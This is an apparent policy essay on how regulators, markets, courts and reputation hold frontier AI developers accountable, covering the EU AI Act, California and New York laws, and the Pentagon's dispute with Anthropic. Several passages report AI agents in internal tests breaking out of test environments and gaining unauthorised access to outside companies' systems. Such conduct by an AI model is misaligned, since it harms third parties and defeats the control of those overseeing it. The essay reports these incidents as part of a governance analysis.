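# Holding frontier AI developers to account: supervisors, markets, reputation and rivals

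## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

Accountability is a relationship in which one party may judge another against a standard and penalize it if it falls short. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are accountable to regulators, governments, courts, investors, customers, the public and, to some extent, one another. These parties have very unequal powers. A court can order a company to pay damages and a customer can cancel a subscription, but a newspaper reader can do little more than think worse of the company.

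### Developers and their suppliers

Companies, rather than universities or governments, built over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford University figures that *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites. The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini; Elon Musk's xAI; Meta; and Microsoft, which trains its own models and also sells OpenAI's. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading developers in China. Laws usually define frontier developers by the amount of computing used in training, and sometimes by revenue as well, so which companies count varies from one law to another.

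Developers in turn depend on suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use to train and run models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures those chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out data centre capacity. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write, label and grade training data. Some companies, most obviously Google and Microsoft, are both developers and suppliers. Very large sums pass between the two groups. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

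### A standard, information and a sanction

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met their responsibilities, and to impose sanctions if they have not. They had the World Bank, multinational firms and powerful states in mind, but the definition also applies well to frontier AI developers. Accountability therefore requires a standard, information about conduct, and a sanction.

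Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and then releases one that does. If it had made no such promise, and no law or accepted norm covered the matter, critics could object to the release but could not identify an obligation the company had failed to meet. If it had made the promise but kept its test results private, nobody outside the company would know it had broken its word. And if everybody knew, but nobody could fine the company, sue it, take business elsewhere or damage its reputation, it could explain its decision and continue as before.

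The standard does not have to be a law. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike over pay and conditions at its contractors' factories, although Grant and Keohane note that Nike had not necessarily broken any law. When a standard has no legal force, they expect accountability to work mainly through reputation and pressure from peers.

A company that must explain itself but faces no consequence is answerable but not accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this distinction in proposing that developers record each consequential decision and the name of the person who made it. They argue that such a record provides only answerability unless a poor explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a punishment. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that there is no accountability at all without a sanction. Kun also wants discussion before the sanction,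 and finds the whole sequence in Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215. Four of a group of 25 barons could confront the king with an offence and demand redress, and the threat of force backed their demand.

Every satisfactory definition of accountability includes information and sanctions, according to Keohane (2003) in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*. Definitions differ on whether discussion is also essential. Keohane treats accountability as a matter of degree. The judging party may not know what to ask for, may not receive what it asks for, and may harm itself by punishing. For example, a business that drops a developer's model in protest has to make do with another one. At the extreme, accountability is purely nominal. Stalin was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but a member who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed.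 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI governance by grading accountability. It is "strained" where outsiders depend on a company's own reports, and "failing" where no information gets out, no competent body receives it, or no consequences follow.

Grant and Keohane also require that people generally recognise both the standard and the judge's authority as legitimate. In an early draft under the same title, Grant and Keohane (2004) illustrate this with Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia. They class NATO's use of force to punish Serbia in 1999 as coercion, and his later trial in The Hague as legal accountability. By the same reasoning, a government that threatens an AI company merely to get its way is coercing it, even if officials call this accountability.

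### Who is entitled to judge

In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, the right to judge belongs to those who entrusted the power, while in their participation model it belongs to those affected by the use of that power.

The delegation and participation models can give very different answers about whom an institution should answer to, as the World Bank shows. Governments created the Bank, fund it and control its board, so on the delegation model it should answer to them. Its loans also change the lives of poor people in borrowing countries, and on the participation model these people are entitled to hold it to account too. The models also imply different ideas of abuse. Under delegation, power-holders abuse their position if they exceed their authority or betray the purpose for which they received it. They can still have considerable discretion. A judge can rule against the government that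 appointed her without failing in her duty, so Grant and Keohane distinguish trustees like her from simple agents, who must do what their principals want. Under participation, the test is whether decisions serve the people who live with them. The difference is hard to see in national elections, because voters both give a government its power and live under it.

Firms fit the delegation model badly. States gave the World Bank its powers and wrote down its purposes, but no body even remotely representative of the world's people ever authorised a multinational company to act. Shareholders do delegate power to managers, but they share the managers' interest in profit, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense. In the terms of Keohane's (2006) *Accountability in World Politics*, a company can have plenty of internal accountability,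 to its owners and funders, but hardly any external accountability, to the people it affects.

The missing authorisation matters more when a company's product sets rules for other people. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that AI does this. Developers write the instructions and safeguards, sometimes called "constitutions", that shape what people around the world can say and find out through a model. Abiri sees this as public authority that the public never authorised, and doubts that better procedures can fix the problem. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having the power to make them.

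*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes the more generous view that companies earn legitimacy through competition, trust in their contracts and accountability to shareholders. This is somewhat persuasive for people who choose to deal with a developer, but much less so for bystanders. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any claim Hugging Face had against OpenAI did not depend on being its customer.

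The participation model suits such cases better, but it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could demand a say in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. General-purpose AI raises the same problem on a larger scale because it affects people as users, workers and bystanders. Many of them are also too weak to impose sanctions themselves. *Accountability in an unequal world* proposes a second-best arrangement for such people, "surrogate accountability", in which a third party acts on their behalf.

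States can partly hold AI developers to account because they charter companies, and so can supervise them and bring them before courts. But Grant and Keohane warn that a democratic government's accountability to its own citizens may work against people elsewhere. The leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, and Kenyans and Brazilians have no vote over the officials who supervise those companies.

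### The seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms in world politics. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms rely mainly on delegation, while market, peer and public reputational mechanisms involve some form of participation. Their examples include the UN Secretary-General's authority over subordinates and the withholding of UN dues.

One rough equivalent in AI comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Each participating company is to designate an independent board committee to oversee safety controls and make sure staff fix any problems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

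| Mechanism | Accountability-holder | Cost it can impose | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Loss of pay, responsibilities or career prospects for subordinates | The board committees that companies agreed to under the White House accord |
| Supervisory | States and their agencies | Restraints on what the organisation may do; loss of office for its head | The European Commission's power to demand information from developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act |
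| Fiscal | Funders | Smaller or conditional budgets | The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues that legislatures attach conditions to money for public AI programmes |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from limits on authority to criminal penalties; for companies, often damages | Authors' copyright suit against Anthropic, which the company agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion |
| Market | Shareholders, lenders and customers | Lost sales; lost or more expensive capital | Investors' freedom to sell Anthropic's shares once the company has listed them |
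| Peer | Similar organisations | Weaker ties, and less support from others | Anthropic's search of its own test records after OpenAI disclosed an incident |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of standing, prestige and self-esteem | Stanford's index of how much developers disclose |

The borders between these categories are loose. In 2003 Keohane counted a company's board of directors as a supervisor of its executives. For AI, it is more useful to class the board with hierarchical accountability, because it sits inside the company, and to keep "supervisory" for public bodies that can compel a company from outside.

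Fiscal accountability is the hardest kind to apply to AI developers because their money comes from investment and sales. It helped the English Parliament gain power in the seventeenth century, and it works on organisations like the UN because they depend on money that governments vote them. Public purchasing gives funders their clearest leverage over developers, but the example in the table is still only a proposal.

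Market accountability, in Grant and Keohane's sense, is owed to investors and consumers, not to an abstract force called the market. They usually punish a company by leaving it. Keohane borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's word for this, "exit", and contrasts it with "voice", the demand for a change. Someone who exits need not say why, so a company can lose business without learning which standard it failed to meet. But financial markets do draw out information, since publicly traded companies disclose much more than privately held ones. Anthropic's preparations for a listing therefore matter for disclosure as well as for the money they may raise.

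The example of peer accountability is weak because it shows influence between peers without a visible sanction. A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts and, by Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, it eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No rival judged Anthropic or withdrew cooperation from it.

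Reputation plays a part in all seven mechanisms, since courts, investors and regulators all take it into account. The separate category of reputational accountability covers situations where nothing more formal is available. Keohane points out that US Supreme Court justices serve for life on salaries that nobody can cut, yet a devastating critique of an opinion can still be a sanction. Such accountability relies almost entirely on openness, which is scarce. *Final Authority in AI Governance* reports that the Stanford index fell from 58 to 40. Low marks have evidently not been enough to make developers disclose more.

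### Prior checks and negotiation constraints

Accountability works after the fact, when somebody examines what a company did, judges it and imposes a penalty, although the prospect of a penalty may also deter the company in advance. Some limits on a company are prior checks rather than accountability, because they prevent it from acting unless another party cooperates. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the US Constitution, in which the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a mechanism of accountability.

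Proposals for governing AI often mix prior checks with accountability after the fact. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to have an independent supervisor who can halt a short list of actions before they happen, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. At most developers today, they say, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. The difference matters most when harm can't be reversed, because a fine then protects people only if the threat of it changes the company's decision beforehand. If a catastrophe happens, that threat has probably already failed.

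A negotiation constraint is a limit that a company accepts because it wants an agreement, without conceding that anyone may judge or punish it. Grant and Keohane explain that states bargaining over tariffs in the nineteenth century constrained one another in this way, but were not accountable to one another because they had undertaken no prior obligations. The White House accord began as a constraint of this kind. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed it with five developers and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord is not a law, and it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

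Even so, a negotiated promise can support accountability later by supplying a standard. If a signatory's board ignored a damning audit, investors and journalists could cite the commitment the company had signed. Grant and Keohane regard such mixtures of negotiation and accountability as normal. Rich countries came under pressure to cut farm subsidies partly because poor countries refused to conclude trade agreements without concessions, and partly because the subsidies had become hard to defend in public. Grant and Keohane also caution, in discussing networks of government agencies, that negotiation restrains the parties only when their interests differ. Parties that want the same thing may collude against others, and rival developers who settle safety standards among themselves could do the same.

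### Brand names and anonymous firms

Grant and Keohane expect companies at the global level to face mainly market and reputational pressure, with media firms and firms with consumer brands facing more of it than more anonymous firms. Consumers can boycott a brand they recognise, so a company whose reputation suffers is likely to lose sales too, which gives it a reason to adopt a code of conduct. Keohane's 2006 article offers some support from studies of sweatshops, tankers and the environment, which found that brand-name corporations often acted more responsibly than anonymous local firms in the same business.

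This implies that OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots the public uses directly, should face more pressure than a developer that sells only to businesses, and far more than a little-known data contractor. Nvidia is harder to place because it is famous but sells its AI chips to other companies, so people who disapprove of how developers use the chips have no obvious purchase to give up. The Nike case also complicates the prediction, because campaigners targeted Nike over bad conditions at its contractors' factories. Pressure on a well-known AI developer might reach its obscure suppliers in the same way, and the events of 2025 and 2026 allow at least a rough test of whether it has.

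## The case for public supervisors

Unlike consumers and journalists, a public supervisor can demand answers from an obscure company as easily as from a famous one. Advocates of supervisory accountability think frontier AI needs it because developers know far more about their models than any government does, and because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would be right.

### Information and discretion

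In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision by two powers. Public servants can obtain a company's unpublished information outside the normal process of investigation, and they have discretion over what to do with it. Both powers come from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level, look at new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

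A legislature that wrote detailed AI rules now would have to guess which dangers will appear, and the rules would probably soon be out of date. If the legislature did nothing, the government would learn of serious problems late, perhaps from the press. A supervisor can begin by monitoring developers, build up expertise, and tighten its demands if the evidence points to greater danger. In Wills's scheme, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing, unless they submitted to supervision. At first the supervisors would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

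Supervisors could also find out about models that a company uses internally but has not announced. Customers cannot judge models they have no access to, and investors may know little more about them. Supervisors' discretion helps here too, because a company that is open with its supervisor can hope for lighter treatment.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reserves supervision for cases that meet three conditions: no other form of regulation would achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to establish, since it depends on how well courts, insurers and markets can do the same job.

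### Companies rather than models

A supervisor also needs to know whom to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should pick out large AI companies, for example by their annual spending on research and development. Most proposals instead pick out models by the amount of computing used to train them, or regulate particular uses of AI.

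Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by reasoning for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

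Training compute is also getting harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the computing lost when a training run fails and restarts. It would also have to decide whether to cover a model trained below the threshold if the company used a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. Each question has several defensible answers, and different states may choose different ones. Developers may also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

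Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing a company's algorithmic secrets, are not tied to any single model. A rule triggered by company size can cover these dangers while applying to only five to ten American firms. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. They want regulation mainly to help the public and policymakers learn about the risks, so their argument supports the information half of Wills's scheme much more than the discretionary half.

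### Testing before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more demanding proposal in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for regulation modelled on bodies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Anthropic used to favour transparency laws because, he explains, the risks were still too vague for good rules. He thinks that changed when the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI poses real dangers to cybersecurity.

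Under this plan, models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would confine this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

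The power to block a release is a check made in advance, while an order to withdraw a model is closer to a sanction. Amodei's support for both is some evidence in their favor, since the rules would bind his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic's size weakens that evidence, because a large developer can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can.

The plan is also weak because it relies on the kind of compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise and because it concentrates on release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a check at release could easily have come too late. Amodei would also require security standards and prompt incident reports, which would help, but Wills's idea of continuous access better suits risks that arise inside the company.

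### The European Union's procedure

The EU's AI Act gives officials more of these powers than any American state law described below. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

Article 53 in the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and to give the AI Office those documents on request. The provider must also give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale.

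Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, and must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 1047 figure, though the Commission is reviewing the threshold. Providers may follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance.

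Article 91 lets the Commission ask a company for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for their answers. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

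The AI Office can then test the model itself. Article 92 permits this if the developer's answers were insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that does not comply with a request, breaches the original duties, or gives bad or missing answers. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever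 is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 91 gives officials less access than a bank supervisor has. They can ask specific questions for a stated purpose, but they have no standing right to attend meetings or browse internal files. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. The AI Office tries to make up for this limited access with regular technical discussions. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) describes these discussions as the Office's first choice for assessing compliance, with formal powers available if they prove insufficient.

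### The Commission's first requests

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The year in between offers some evidence that formal powers matter. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. European officials could examine OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos only if the companies let them. OpenAI volunteered access in May, but the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic without reaching that stage, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

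The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August, according to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal discussions. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they complied with copyright law. The other set concerned security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring models after release.

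The Commission did not name the companies that received its information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said the safety questions had gone to the largest companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

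In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that more questions had gone out on 6 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission was still assessing the replies when Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* appeared on 6 December, and it had neither opened proceedings nor fined anyone.

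OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the first incidents before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But by November, Virkkunen had admitted that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to answer can't produce information that a company doesn't have, but it may give the company a reason to start looking for it.

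The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's supporters can also cite Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from developing them as well as from selling them. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose. If the companies won, the Commission would have much weaker powers during internal testing, where Wills thinks supervision is especially useful.

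### American state laws

California and New York have adopted a lighter version of the same idea. Developers must publish safety rules and report incidents, or face fines. Amodei classes both states' laws, and SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency legislation, and says Anthropic helped to pass them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
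| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Who enforces | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
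| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The developer largely writes its own standard, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow the framework or for making false statements. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These give officials some information about unreleased systems, but the developer writes the summaries, and officials have no right to test a model as the Commission can.

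California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody could therefore fall outside this part of the definition, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

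New York's law comes closer to supervision because it creates a permanent office to watch the developers and report on them each year, though the office has no power to stop a release. The department that houses it already supervises banks and insurers, so the office can draw on staff who know how to examine reluctant companies.

Illinois goes further on verification by requiring audits from 2028, and California passed its own audit law in 2026. Audits address a weakness of SB 53, under which the state mostly sees what a developer chooses to write. An independent auditor can compare the published framework with what the staff did. The value of an audit will depend on who picks and pays the auditor, and on whether officials act on a bad result.

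Little of this has been tested. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were also investigating the incidents, but those investigations may not lead to penalties.

All three laws in the table mix the approaches that Ball and Ramakrishnan compare. The EU bases its presumption on compute alone, while the two states add a revenue test. The revenue test exempts universities and small start-ups. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell, which a test based on research spending would cover.

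### The Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office, but some general-purpose regulators can do part of its work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect a particular offence. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It opened further inquiries into AI companies in 2026.

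The FTC has powers of inquiry similar to those Wills recommends, but the standard it enforces is whether a business practice is unfair or deceptive. It might well be able to act against a developer that misled customers about its safety testing, but it might not be able to act against one that honestly announced a dangerous experiment. The FTC is therefore better placed to police broken promises than to decide how much risk is acceptable.

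State attorneys general used charity law to obtain firmer control over OpenAI in October 2025. A non-profit controlled the company, and attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under the conditions of their consent, the non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who must put the non-profit's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The non-profit's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

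Like other negotiated promises, these conditions can now serve as a standard, and they constrain the company's decisions more than SB 53 does. But they depend on a committee inside OpenAI using its power. They also apply only to OpenAI, because it was once a charity, and the attorneys general would have no similar leverage over a developer that had never been one.

### Capture, scarce expertise and unused powers

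Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry they oversee. Companies can offer them much higher salaries, and officials who spend years with the same executives may come to share their outlook. The problem is worse when supervisors have discretion than when they apply fixed rules, and confidentiality makes it harder to notice. Bank regulators have partial remedies, such as moving staff between institutions every few years and making them wait before they join a company they supervised. Having several supervisors also helps, because a developer that won over officials in California would still have to satisfy officials in the European Union.

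Expertise is a more immediate problem. Before the AI Office's full powers applied, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, and Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or at least 120 in all. The AI Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, and businesses that build on the models can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Wills hopes that the chance to make important public decisions will attract people whose pay governments can't match. Britain's AI Security Institute is encouraging because, according to The Decoder, it was testing Mythos directly when EU officials still had no access.

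The sceptics' best evidence comes from banking. Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, collapsed in March 2023 after years of close supervision, and the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by its rival UBS. In a report that December, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, said it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. FINMA had plainly seen that something was wrong, but it had no power to fine banks. It used the report to ask for that power, along with rules that would make named senior managers responsible for failures.

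Stronger powers would not necessarily have been enough. Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month in the United States, where Congress had given bank supervisors a wide range of penalties. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Harvard law professor Tarullo (2026) notes that the supervisory shortcomings there and at two other failed banks lasted for years, under both Republican and Democratic appointees. He argues that supervision is prone to periodic failure even when the people in charge believe in it. Congress never specified how safe banks should be, so examiners lack a clear standard. Their superiors struggle to judge how well they are doing, and the procedures agencies introduce to direct them can discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision worthwhile.

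Much of this carries over to AI. The risk of a catastrophe is at least as hard to measure as the risk of a bank failure, and the AI Act does not quantify how much risk is tolerable. Politics can also weaken a supervisor quickly. Tarullo cites a report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Bloomberg expects formal EU investigations to increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

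Tarullo's history also offers some reassurance about unused powers. In the nineteenth century, federal bank supervisors' main sanction was to close the bank, which was so severe that they often tolerated violations instead. Congress later added smaller penalties, including orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. The AI Act already gives the Commission intermediate steps between a letter and a ban. Four months without a fine is also a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence, send preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. The Commission's inaction would be harder to excuse if it found serious breaches when assessing the OpenAI and Anthropic replies and still did nothing.

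## The case for direct government orders

In the first half of 2026, while the European Commission was still waiting for its enforcement powers, the American government twice acted against Anthropic within days under existing laws. In February it told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in June it barred foreigners from two new ones.

Direct government orders are fast and can cost a company far more than a fine. A national government is a large customer, and it can cite national security to exclude a supplier or restrict an export. It does not have to wait for legislators to agree on what makes a model dangerous, which matters if the danger appears suddenly. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, whereas Anthropic estimated that the February measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Tom Wheeler,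 a former head of the American communications regulator, calls the result of voluntary compliance "only a suggestion, not a standard" in remarks reported by TechCentral. He has noted that international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms always prohibited two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without human supervision. The Pentagon accepted these terms, gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

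That autumn, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.

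Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

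At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade any company that did business with the military from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Some agencies cut off access that day.

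The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought somebody had crossed Anthropic's limits. In November he gave CNBC a simpler reason, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so a company that forbids weapons development and battlefield management is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two Lin found in the contract talks.

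*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a better argument for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The argument is that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that military missions depend on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Elected politicians are responsible for the armed forces and voters can remove them, whereas Amodei was not elected.

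### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation of covered technology by "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
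| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. During the case, the Pentagon stopped arguing that Anthropic could do so and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. That left officials' distrust of Anthropic, which they based largely on its statements to the press. Lin concluded that they had punished the company for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She noted that the White House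 was still discussing joint work on Mythos with Anthropic, even though the government had portrayed the company as a potential saboteur.

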